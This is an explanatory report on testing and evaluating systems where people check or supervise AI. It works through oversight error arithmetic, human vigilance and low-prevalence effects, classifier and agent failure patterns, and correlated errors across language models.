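# Testing people and AI systems together when they make different errors

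## Why the person belongs in the system under test

Test and evaluation of AI-enabled systems means finding out how they behave and judging whether they are fit for a stated use. Most of these systems involve a person. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked suspicious areas, or an analyst reviews the labels that a classifier has put on aerial photographs. The result depends on both the person and the software, which tend to make errors on different cases and for different reasons. Testing the software alone measures its error rate, but not how many of those errors the person will catch or how many correct results the person will spoil.

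An AI-enabled system is one in which a component built with AI performs part of the task. The US Department of Defense's manual on the operational testing of such systems has a similarly broad definition, covering any software, hardware or tool that operates "in whole or in part" using AI (DoD, 2024). The combined system is the AI-enabled system together with the people who operate, check or supervise it.

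An agent's error profile describes which cases it fails on, how it fails, how repeatably and with what confidence. Two agents with the same error rate can have quite different profiles. For example, two classifiers might each mislabel 5% of aerial photographs, but one might fail on blurred pictures and the other on rare types of vehicle. Copies of one machine, however, tend to share a profile. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US non-profit research organisation, expects machines with the same design and training to fail in identical ways, so a fault in one copy will probably appear in all of them.

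### Developmental and operational testing

Testing means gathering evidence on how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation means judging that evidence against stated criteria. The US Air Force has divided the work similarly, with testing centred on collecting data and evaluation on comparing expected with actual performance, according to *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF).

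Engineers use developmental testing during design to verify that components, subsystems and the integrated product meet their technical specifications and the contract. Operational testing measures whether the system can accomplish its mission when its intended users operate it in realistic conditions. The definition in DoD's general instruction on operational testing (DoD, 2024) requires "typical military users".

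The Air Force has kept developmental and operational testing of aircraft separate. A design that passes developmental testing moves on to operational testing, and returns to the developmental phase if it fails there. Ordinary users therefore first try the system late, when changes are expensive. The National Academies committee concluded that this strict separation does not work for AI, because developers retrain models as conditions change and the retrained models have to be tested again.

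DoD (2020) already called for developmental tests in which actual operators run whole scenarios in a controlled environment, so that testers learn about the interface before the operational phase. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that early tests of how people and machines work together, and of whether people's trust matches the machine's real reliability, help developers avoid the cost of rework. But Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testers have concentrated on the technical artefact and neglected how it fits in with its operators. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that its models and measures for people working with autonomous machines are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

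Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) argue in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* that testing the person and the machine separately and combining the results is not enough, because a team's performance cannot be inferred from knowledge of its members. In their example, a drone locates survivors in a collapsed building, a ground robot pulls them out of the rubble, and a human medic treats them. Each may do its own part well while the team loses people because the drone and the robot do not coordinate on who is most badly hurt. A mission may also succeed even though the person or the machine performed poorly, and a tester who records only the outcome will miss the weakness. Wojton and colleagues therefore want measures of the interaction, such as how workload moves between members and whether they share an accurate picture of the situation.

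### Four working arrangements

The consequences of an error depend on who acts and who checks. The machine may suggest a diagnosis or a label and leave the decision to the person. It may make a decision that takes effect only after the person approves it. It may act on its own while the person supervises and intervenes when something looks wrong. Or it may check the person's work, as when software checks a doctor's prescription for dangerous drug combinations.

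| Arrangement | When the machine is wrong | When the person is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | The person may adopt the wrong advice and drop a correct judgement of their own | The person turns down correct advice, and the wrong decision stands |
| The person approves | The error takes effect if the person signs it off | The person blocks a correct output or rewrites it wrongly |
| The person supervises | The error takes effect at once and continues until the person notices and steps in | The person misses a failure, reacts too late, or interrupts a machine that was working properly |
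| The machine checks the person | The machine gives no warning of a mistake, or a false alarm leads the person to undo correct work | The mistake takes effect unless the machine flags it and the person heeds the warning |

Advice and approval look similar on paper, but advice requires more of the person. Advice has no effect until somebody makes a decision. In an approval step, the checker receives a decision that has already been made and, if tired or hurried, can pass it with a click. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes approval from monitoring and recommends choosing between such safeguards according to the stakes.

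*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides supervision into monitoring and intervention. It treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the supervisor watches a stream of mostly normal behaviour over time for cues that point to trouble. The supervisor can miss a problem or raise a false alarm, and trying harder to avoid one error usually produces more of the other. The cues can also be poor, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a supervisor needs some signal that distinguishes a bad action from a merely unusual one. Detecting a problem helps only if the supervisor also has the opportunity and the means to stop the machine, override it or modify its output. A test of supervision therefore has to measure detection and intervention separately, or a poor result will not show which of them failed.

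Users also don't always divide the work with the machine as the design documents specify. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), another chapter of the Air Force study, predicts that the division of work will change continuously, with the machine taking on more as people gain confidence in it. An analyst who at first checks each suggestion against the photograph may, after a month of good suggestions, approve them without checking. Test results from the first week would then no longer describe how the analyst and the machine work together.

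### The 2024 session in Seoul

*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) records a session on this problem at the September 2024 meeting on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul. The speakers were David Helmer of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Michael Boardman of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Kate Conroy of Queensland University of Technology, Adam Hepworth of the Australian Army and Manoj Harjani of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

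In their background text, Helmer and colleagues suggest that a system with a 95% reliable algorithm, but whose errors people struggle to correct, may be less reliable in use than one with a 90% reliable algorithm and a better match between person and machine. This goes against the usual way of ranking algorithms. They offer no data for it. The figures are illustrative, and they call measuring the trade-off an open problem.

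Many military systems are built on the assumption that a person will step in and fix the machine's errors, and Helmer holds that testers generally don't check effectively whether this is true. He also points out that a person may overrule the machine when it has made the correct choice, a case that accounts often leave out. Researchers on oversight know about both problems, so the gap Helmer describes is more in test practice than in theory. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes people who rely on a machine too much and miss its errors, and people who trust it too little, or themselves too much, and override accurate outputs.

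Helmer is also more pessimistic than Wojton and colleagues about simple equipment. Wojton and colleagues reserve their new measures for machines that count as teammates, which must pursue the same goal as the person, affect the situation and coordinate their actions with others. They think existing measures work well for people who use tools. Helmer sees fundamental gaps in predicting human behaviour even with simple systems, and Helmer and colleagues note that operators regularly surprise designers with how they use equipment that contains no AI. Helmer seems to have the better case. A classifier that labels photographs for an analyst is a tool under Wojton and colleagues' definition, but the analyst can still accept its errors or reject its correct labels.

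Boardman defined the system under test more broadly, to include the user and the user's training, understanding of the machine and ability to influence it when necessary. A shorter training course therefore changes the system under test, even if the software stays the same. He also wanted testers to repeat their work whenever the context of use changes, in the field if necessary. Harjani warned that the standards a military adopts will depend on which interest group inside it wins.

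The audience, about a fifth of whom worked mainly in test and evaluation, disagreed about what human-centred testing is. When the organisers polled them, more than half agreed that it means testing systems with human operators in the intended context before use. But more people rejected than accepted the statement that it involves measuring human performance with AI-enabled systems. The poll was informal and loosely worded, so it is weak evidence, but it is hard to see how one could test systems with human operators without measuring how those operators perform.

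### The arithmetic of a person who checks a machine

Three rates are enough to make the Seoul comparison exact. Let e be the machine's error rate. Let c be the correction rate, the share of the machine's errors that the person puts right. Let v be the wrongful override rate, the share of the machine's correct outputs that the person replaces with a wrong one. A final error can then come about in two ways. Either the machine is wrong and the person fails to put it right, which happens in e(1 − c) of all cases, or the machine is right and the person overrules it, which happens in (1 − e)v of them. Hence:

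final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)v

The table applies this to 1,000 cases for each of two systems. All the rates in it are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine error rate e | 5% | 10% |
| Correction rate c | 20% | 70% |
| Wrongful override rate v | 2% | 1% |
| Machine errors in 1,000 cases | 50 | 100 |
| Machine errors that remain after the check | 40 | 30 |
| New errors that the person adds | 19 | 9 |
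| Final error | 5.9% | 3.9% |

System A has a better algorithm than System B but produces a worse result. Its checker corrects 10 errors and adds 19, so the machine would have done better alone, with an error rate of 5%. According to the National Academies, one basic measure of success is whether the person and the AI together outperform the person alone, the AI alone or the previous version of the combined system. System B outperforms its AI alone, but System A does not. Comparing either system with the person alone would require the error rate of people who work without the machine, which the formula does not provide.

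A check lowers the error rate only when it removes more errors than it adds. This happens when ec is greater than (1 − e)v, so c/v must exceed (1 − e)/e. That threshold is 9 for a machine with a 10% error rate, 19 at 5%, and 99 at 1%. The checker from System B, with a ratio of 70, would therefore raise the error rate of a 99% accurate machine from 1% to about 1.3%. As machines improve, there are fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil, so Helmer's neglected case becomes the larger part of the total.

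The formula can also be written as v + e(1 − c − v), which shows what the Seoul claim depends on. If people corrected and overrode both machines at the same rates, the machine with the lower error rate would give the better system whenever c and v add up to less than 100%. The order reverses only because people correct and override the two machines at different rates. In the invented example, most of the difference comes from the correction rate. Even with no wrongful overrides, System A's error rate would be 4.0%, slightly higher than System B's. If overrides stayed at 2%, System A's checker would have to correct 60% of the machine's errors to match System B.

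Researchers have measured rates close to these. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a hit rate, the probability that a person accepts correct advice, and a false alarm rate, the probability that a person accepts incorrect advice. If these rates cover every case in a task with only two possible answers, v is 100% minus the hit rate and c is 100% minus the false alarm rate. With more than two answers, the calculation for c is less reliable because a person can reject one wrong answer and choose another. Some of the published rates were calculated by dividing how far the advice changed people's answers by how far it could have changed them. This leaves out people who would have agreed with the machine anyway, so a tester who put those rates straight into the formula would get the wrong result.

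The formula gives all errors equal weight, although a missed tumour and a needless biopsy do different amounts of harm. It also suits work that comes as separate cases but fits supervision poorly, because a correction that arrives two seconds late may be useless.

Most importantly, c and v are averages over the outputs of one particular machine. An analyst who knows vehicles well but cannot make out a blurred photograph would catch many errors of the classifier that fails on rare vehicles and few of the one that fails on blur, although both classifiers are wrong 5% of the time. A correction rate measured with one classifier therefore does not predict the rate with the other.

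## How human errors and machine errors differ

A checker is less likely to catch a machine's error if the checker would have made the same one. People's errors vary with how long they have been working, what they expect to see and whether they are paying attention. An image classifier's errors depend on the picture and the training data, so it repeats an error whenever it receives the same picture. Unlike an image classifier, a language model can answer the same question differently on two runs, yet models from different companies often give the same wrong answer.

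### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason defined a human error as an activity that does not achieve its goal, and his best-known scheme divides errors into slips, lapses and mistakes. In a slip, the person has a sound plan but carries it out wrongly, as when an analyst means to reject a label but clicks "approve". In a lapse, the person forgets a step, perhaps because the phone rang. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong. For example, an analyst who wrongly believes that only one type of truck has six wheels may relabel every six-wheeled vehicle as that type.

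People can often catch their own slips because the result does not match what they meant to do. Mistakes lack this signal, and a colleague who took the same training course may not notice them either.

A test log doesn't show the difference, since the entry reads "approved" in all three cases. Testers can instead record the outward form of the error, as the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel proposed. His simple forms include leaving out an action, repeating it, doing it too early or too late, and replacing it with another. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020) lists these forms along with several rival schemes. To find the cause, the tester has to question the person or vary the conditions.

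Skilled people make regular errors of their own. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) describes radiologists who stop searching after finding one abnormality and so overlook a second, and others who stay fixed on their first impression. It reports that nearly half of missed breast cancers are visible in retrospect on earlier images. Interpreting that figure requires caution, because a reviewer who knows where the tumour later appeared will find more on the old image than one who doesn't.

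### Fading attention and rare targets

Research on fading attention goes back to laboratory studies that Mackworth published in 1948. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that people in these studies became less likely to detect brief targets the longer they watched for them. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of the loss in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. It comes sooner when the task is harder. A ten-minute trial of people checking a machine would therefore miss much of the decline.

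A watcher who detects fewer targets may have lost sensitivity, which is the ability to tell a target from its background. Or the watcher may see as well as before but demand stronger evidence before reporting anything, which psychologists call a stricter criterion. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites work that attributes much of the decline to a stricter criterion, driven by motivation and effort. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call this decline, the vigilance decrement, one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but say that explaining it remains a central open problem after more than 75 years. Testers can still tell the two apart in their own data by counting false alarms as well as misses, because a stricter criterion lowers the number of false alarms while lost sensitivity does not.

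People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This low-prevalence effect differs from the classic vigilance decrement. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the targets in Mackworth's vigilance tasks appear briefly and vanish, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Only three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America are likely to have breast cancer, so a radiologist mostly looks at healthy images.

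Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Over nine months they added 100 known cases, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They added the cases slowly enough to keep the share of cancers at about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers and each of the other eight by at least one, so the images alone do not explain those errors.

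The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which seems right but does not rule out every other explanation.

False positives fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, but the difference was not statistically significant. Detections fell from 88% to 70%. If the radiologists had changed only their criterion for calling a case abnormal, the standard equal-variance model of signal detection predicts that false positives would have fallen to about 10%. The observed rate was higher, so the radiologists may also have been somewhat worse at telling abnormal cases from healthy ones in the clinic. The sample was too small to confirm this, with only 50 healthy cases, each read once in the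 clinic.

Mind wandering may account for much of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering explained most of the difference between the two groups. The participants were members of the public working online, they reported on their own thoughts, and a 10% target rate is high compared with screening. If the result carries over to professionals, shorter sessions may help more than telling them to be less cautious about reporting targets.

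The low-prevalence effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including a second searcher and enforced slower responses. Only one, bursts of displays with frequent targets and feedback on each answer, increased the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence from outside hospitals that airport screeners miss more when targets are rare and that drivers notice fewer hazards when hazards are rare.

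A person who checks an accurate machine is also searching for rare targets. If the machine is right 99% of the time, its errors are about as rare as the cancers that Evans and colleagues planted. As the machine improves, the person may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors. A tester who saves time by including more machine errors in a trial than would normally occur will probably overestimate that share.

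Human performance varies from person to person, and also from hour to hour in the same person. Stress, motivation and a tendency to daydream affect how fast a person's vigilance declines, according to *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*. A single average for "the operator" combines both kinds of variation, so a tester who needs to separate them has to test several people, each on several occasions.

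### Estimating a human error probability

Human reliability analysis tries to turn such knowledge into numbers. Safety engineers use it to estimate a human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a defined task under defined conditions. They first identify the errors that could occur and then put a probability on each. One published method is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique. The assessor takes a nominal probability P₀ for the type of task and lists the conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum factor F, and the assessor judges what share a of its full effect applies:

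error probability = P₀ × [(F₁ − 1)a₁ + 1] × [(F₂ − 1)a₂ + 1] × …

Suppose an analyst checks a classifier's labels against photographs and would overlook a wrong label 2% of the time in good conditions. The figures in this example are invented to show the arithmetic; HEART has its own tables of nominal probabilities and maximum factors.

| Condition | Maximum factor F | Share that applies a | Factor used |
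|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of time | 5 | 50% | 3 |
| Poor image quality | 4 | 33% | 2 |

The estimate is 0.02 × 3 × 2, or 12%. An equally reasonable assessor might put the shares at 75% and 67%, which gives factors of 4 and 3 and doubles the estimate for the same job to 24%. The product can also exceed 100%. With both conditions at full strength the estimate is 40%, and a further condition with a factor of 3 would raise it to an impossible 120%.

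The figures on rare targets allow a rough check of HEART's multiplying step. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, rarity multiplied misses by about 4.3. Applying that factor to the 12% miss rate of radiologists in the laboratory gives a predicted miss rate of about 51% in the clinic, but the actual rate was 30%. An estimate 1.7 times too high may be good enough for finding the weakest step in a procedure, but it would be useless for choosing between two screen designs with similar results. This single comparison between untrained searchers and experts illustrates the problem of carrying a factor from one task to another, but it does not validate or refute HEART.

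According to Askarpour's review of human models for robotics, methods for estimating human error depend strongly on the case they were developed for and need serious adaptation elsewhere. The accuracy of their probabilities depends on the data behind them, and very few large data sets cover people working with robots. A tester can use these estimates to decide which human errors to look for, then measure their rates with real operators.

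### Errors that every copy repeats

Unlike a person, a conventional classifier does not get tired. Its internal settings stay fixed after training, so the same image normally produces the same output, right or wrong. Its weaknesses come mainly from its training examples. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, an IDA paper by Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), describes a classifier whose training pictures labelled "contains a cat" show only house cats and tigers. That classifier will probably do badly on cougars, even though there are no flaws in its design or bugs in its code.

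The cougar is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and what it encounters in use. Shift does the most harm when the model has learned the wrong cue. If every training photograph of a certain tank shows it on snow, a classifier can score well by recognising snow. Tests on photographs from the same winter would not reveal this, but the classifier might then fail to recognise the tank in a desert.

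A change in surroundings can make an automated system's design dangerous. In March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile, and its crew fired a missile that killed both airmen. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the army had deployed the batteries expecting heavy missile attacks. In the first 30 days, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that a Patriot might have had to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system had misidentified one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. Other failures contributed to the shootdown, including missing communications equipment and a breakdown in the signals that identify friendly aircraft.

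People therefore miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A machine with a fixed threshold misses the same share as before if the targets look the same, but a larger share of its alarms are false. Rare targets also cause problems when machines are trained. Sparrow and colleagues explain that developers often have too few examples of a rare event and reuse them, so the model may learn their peculiarities. The test examples then resemble the training examples, and the results look better than they should.

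An attacker can also cause errors deliberately with adversarial inputs, which are altered to make a model fail, sometimes through changes a person would not notice. The attacker can test alterations on one copy of the model, then use one that works against all the other copies. Random samples of ordinary cases will hardly ever include such inputs, so Brookings recommends red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

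Some machine errors look absurd to people. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared thirteen classifiers with three sets of human labels on small photographs of ten everyday things, such as cats, trucks and ships. The classifiers were 84.5% to 90.0% accurate and people about 82%, but people did better than the classifiers on the images for which the classifiers reported low confidence. People's accuracy hardly depended on how hard an image was for the machines. It rose with the classifiers' confidence at a slope of 0.11, compared with 1.00 for the classifiers' own accuracy.

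A classifier that must divide 100% of its confidence among a fixed set of labels can be highly confident and still wrong. If it has ten labels and none of them fits a photograph of a tractor, it may put nearly all of its confidence on "truck".

Copies of the same system are likely to share their faults, so Sparrow and colleagues warn of failures across a whole operating force, possibly at the same moment. Suppose ten drones each misidentify a vehicle 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would misidentify the same vehicle in about one in ten trillion cases. If the drones are identical and receive the same image, all ten will be wrong in one in 20 cases. The average number of errors is the same either way, so a test that reports only the error rate will not show the difference.

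The argument applies fully only when the machines and their inputs both match. Ten drones around one vehicle see it from ten angles, some of which may be easier, but fog, a new paint scheme or an opponent's deliberate trick could affect every view at once. IDA argues about likely behaviour and does not measure it, but the logic is hard to dispute for machines that share a blind spot. For example, Sparrow and colleagues describe a car radar system that ignores stationary objects when the car is moving fast, because reacting to all of them would cause constant false alarms. In every car with that design, the driver has to notice a parked fire engine.

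### Language models and agents

A language model usually selects its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. The variation grows when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) investigates three possible sources of this variation: randomness in the model and its environment, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the agent's plan.

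*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency in an agent's outcomes from consistency in the path it takes and in the time and money it uses. An agent that reaches the right result by a different route each time may satisfy its user, but its failures are hard for a supervisor to spot because there is no normal pattern to compare them with.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compares two measures that researchers use to describe outcomes over repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k matters to a developer who can pick the best of five attempts, while an operator who gets one attempt and has to rely on it every day cares about pass^k.

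In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent built on the model Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each and passed 19.3% of single runs. It passed 24 tasks (28%) at least once and 12 (14%) all five times. If its behaviour had been perfectly repeatable, both shares would have been 19.3%. If each run of every task had had an independent 19.3% chance of passing, about 66% of tasks would have passed at least once and almost none all five times. The agent's results were much closer to repeatable behaviour. It failed 63 tasks every time, and its results varied between runs on only 12.

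*AgentLens* (2026) found a similar concentration with a different model, GLM-5.1. Over five runs of 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. But the overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, so an evaluator who saw just that score would have thought the agent was consistent.

Detecting smaller differences takes more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis on 500 software tasks, which found that testers need about nine runs to detect a gain of two percentage points and about 36 to detect a gain of one. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed, as is usual when averaging noisy results. Adding people to the test requires still more runs, because both the agent and the person vary.

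Errors can also build up along a chain of steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 50 steps without an error in about 61% of attempts. At 98% per step, this falls to 36%. This assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for agents. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that each output becomes the next input. An early misreading can spoil every later step, but an agent that checks its work may recover from several errors. Testers therefore cannot calculate a mission's reliability simply by multiplying the reliability of single answers.

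Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices and identified eight underlying assumptions that hold less well for agents, including that behaviour repeats and that evidence stays current. An agent with a memory changes as it works, even when nobody updates its software, much as a human operator changes with experience. Two agents that began as copies may differ after a month with different users.

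### The same wrong answer from different models

Evidence suggests that using models from different companies, instead of copies of one model, reduces shared errors less than a buyer might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a set of 349 models, tested on questions with more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

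Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors, so models appear to make more similar errors as they improve. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

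Comparing the models' errors with random choice probably makes the models look more alike than they are. Examination questions often have one tempting wrong answer and two implausible ones, and people who get such a question wrong would also mostly choose the tempting one. Kim and colleagues showed that different models fail in similar ways, but they did not give the questions to people, so they did not show that models do this more than students would.

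In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but nobody could have known which model to believe without already knowing the law.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how strongly AI models' forecasting errors correlate. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all since superseded, estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was r = 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

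A standard formula shows what such a correlation costs. When n forecasters have equally variable errors with an average correlation r, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance as much as this number of independent forecasters would:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

For three models at 0.77 the result is about 1.2. For three people at 0.2 it is about 2.1.

The contrast is probably too strong. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors because they face the same outcomes. Some of the 0.77 correlation reflects events that nobody could have foreseen. The human range also comes from earlier research on different questions, so the comparison is loose.

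Shared errors can matter even when no single organisation runs many copies of a model. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview at all. If the employers had ranked applicants independently at random, the share would have been about 0.3%. Testing one employer's system would not reveal this harm, because it comes from several employers rejecting the same applicants.

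### Five points of comparison

| | Person | Conventional classifier | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the error | Lost attention, expectation, haste, poor conditions or a wrong belief | Features of the input that the model handles badly, often after distribution shift | Features of the task, unclear instructions, chance and earlier steps |
| Repeatability | The same person may get the same case right another day, but repeats errors that come from a wrong belief | Normally the same result every time | Stable on some tasks and variable on others |
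| Spread | Colleagues often differ, except where they share training or conditions | Identical copies fail together on identical inputs | Copies may vary by run, and different models often give the same wrong answer |
| Warning signs | Long time on task, slow or hesitant answers, disagreement with colleagues | Low confidence, unfamiliar inputs, disagreement between models | Different answers on repeated runs, a departure from the usual path |
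| Recovery | May notice a slip, and can be slow to give up a mistake | None unless another component or a person steps in, but one repair can reach every copy | May correct itself, or build on the error |

The warning signs are less reliable than they appear in the table. Liu and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy rose steeply with its confidence, so sending low-confidence cases to a person makes sense, but this misses confident errors. Disagreement between models is also a reason to send a case to a person. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models often choose the same wrong answer. Liu and colleagues also measured "agreement" as the share of classifiers that got the image right, which a tester can calculate but a user cannot without an answer key.

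People show signs of difficulty that machines do not, such as slow responses and disagreement with each other. People made the most errors on the images that they took longest to label or disagreed on most, and these images were also harder for the classifiers. A human checker's hesitation is therefore a reason to doubt the machine's answer too, so response times are worth recording in a joint test.

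Recovering from an error includes finding out why it happened. A supervisor can ask a person what they saw and why they acted as they did, though the answer may be incomplete. With a machine, as Sparrow and colleagues explain, the wrong action alone does not show whether the system misperceived the scene, reasoned badly or chose the wrong response. Developers need records of the system's internal state to tell which occurred. Sometimes they find a fault they can repair, and sometimes a trade-off, as with a radar that can miss fewer targets only by raising more false alarms.

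Sparrow and colleagues cite research in which people built up trust in a machine that repeated the same error, because they could learn to expect it. An analyst who knows that a classifier always fails on cougars can check every large cat. Nobody can prepare in the same way for a colleague's lapses of attention or for an agent that fails one run in five.

### Where the contrast weakens

Human errors are not independent either. Radiologists who trained at the same school may overlook the same unusual tumour, and everybody who follows a faulty manual will make the same mistake. Shared conditions also link people's errors, since a low rate of cancer affects the whole department and a night shift tires everyone who works it. Humans therefore have a version of the fleet-wide failure that IDA fears from machines, but it is milder because colleagues under the same pressure still fail on different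 cases. In the study by Evans and colleagues, shared conditions raised the miss rate for the whole practice but did not determine which cancer a given radiologist would miss.

Machine errors often begin with people. Liu and colleagues trained their classifiers on human labels, nearly a fifth of which were wrong, yet every classifier was more accurate than the people. A likely reason is that training averages out scattered errors. If ten people each mislabel a different cat, their mistakes form no pattern for the model to learn, but the model would learn an error that most annotators share. If so, the human errors that remain in the model are the shared ones, which a human checker is least likely to notice.

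Spiro offers some evidence that models learned their biases from people. Before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, human forecasters tended to err too high or too low on the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. Later human forecasts showed no such resemblance. But each correlation rests on only five subject areas, the first just misses statistical significance, and the later period had only 60 questions, so the pattern could also be due to chance.

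Shared human labels do not fully explain why classifiers resemble each other. Liu and colleagues retrained their classifiers with different sets of human labels and, in a separate experiment, with different network designs. The classifiers' judgements still resembled each other more than they resembled people's. Something other than the particular labels or network design seems to lead them to make the same errors. For the images in that study, replacing one classifier with another would have changed the error profile less than adding a person, even a less accurate one.

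## Measuring whether people and machines fail on the same cases

The difference between people and classifiers that Liu and colleagues found may not hold for other tasks. To check, a tester has the person and the machine answer the same cases separately, then marks each answer right or wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, recommend shuffling the cases for each person. Otherwise, two people who both tire towards the end would appear to find the same cases hard.

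The table shows an invented result for 1,000 photographs.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 883 | 17 | 900 |
| Person wrong | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The totals give the accuracies, 90% for the person and 95% for the machine, but do not determine the four inner numbers. With the same totals, there could be anywhere from 0 to 50 joint errors, cases where both are wrong.

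Equal accuracy does not show that two agents fail on the same cases. Two agents that each get 50 of 1,000 cases wrong may share all of those errors or none. Their raw agreement is also misleading. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that two agents with 95% accuracy agree on at least 90% of cases even if they share no errors, because both are usually right.

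### Error consistency

If the person and the machine in the table failed independently, the machine would be wrong on 5% of the 100 photographs that the person got wrong. We would therefore expect 5 joint errors, but there are 33.

Error consistency measures how far two agents are right and wrong on the same cases beyond what their accuracies predict by chance. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that researchers in medicine and the social sciences use to compare two raters:

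κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both agents are right or both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. In the table, both are right on 883 photographs and both are wrong on 33, so the observed agreement is 0.916. The expected agreement is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong, or 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.860. Hence:

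κ = (0.916 − 0.860) / (1 − 0.860) = 0.056 / 0.140 = 0.40

Kappa is 1 when two agents fail on exactly the same cases, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. The two agents with 95% accuracy and no shared errors have a kappa of about −0.05, despite agreeing on 90% of cases.

The person and the machine in the table could not reach a kappa of 1, because the person makes twice as many errors as the machine. Kappa would be highest if all 50 of the machine's errors were on cases the person also got wrong. The observed agreement would then be 0.95, and kappa would be 0.09 / 0.14, or 0.64. The upper bound that Geirhos and colleagues derived in 2020 is looser, because it depends only on the expected agreement and is always 1 once that exceeds 50%. A tester needs both error rates to find the tighter limit.

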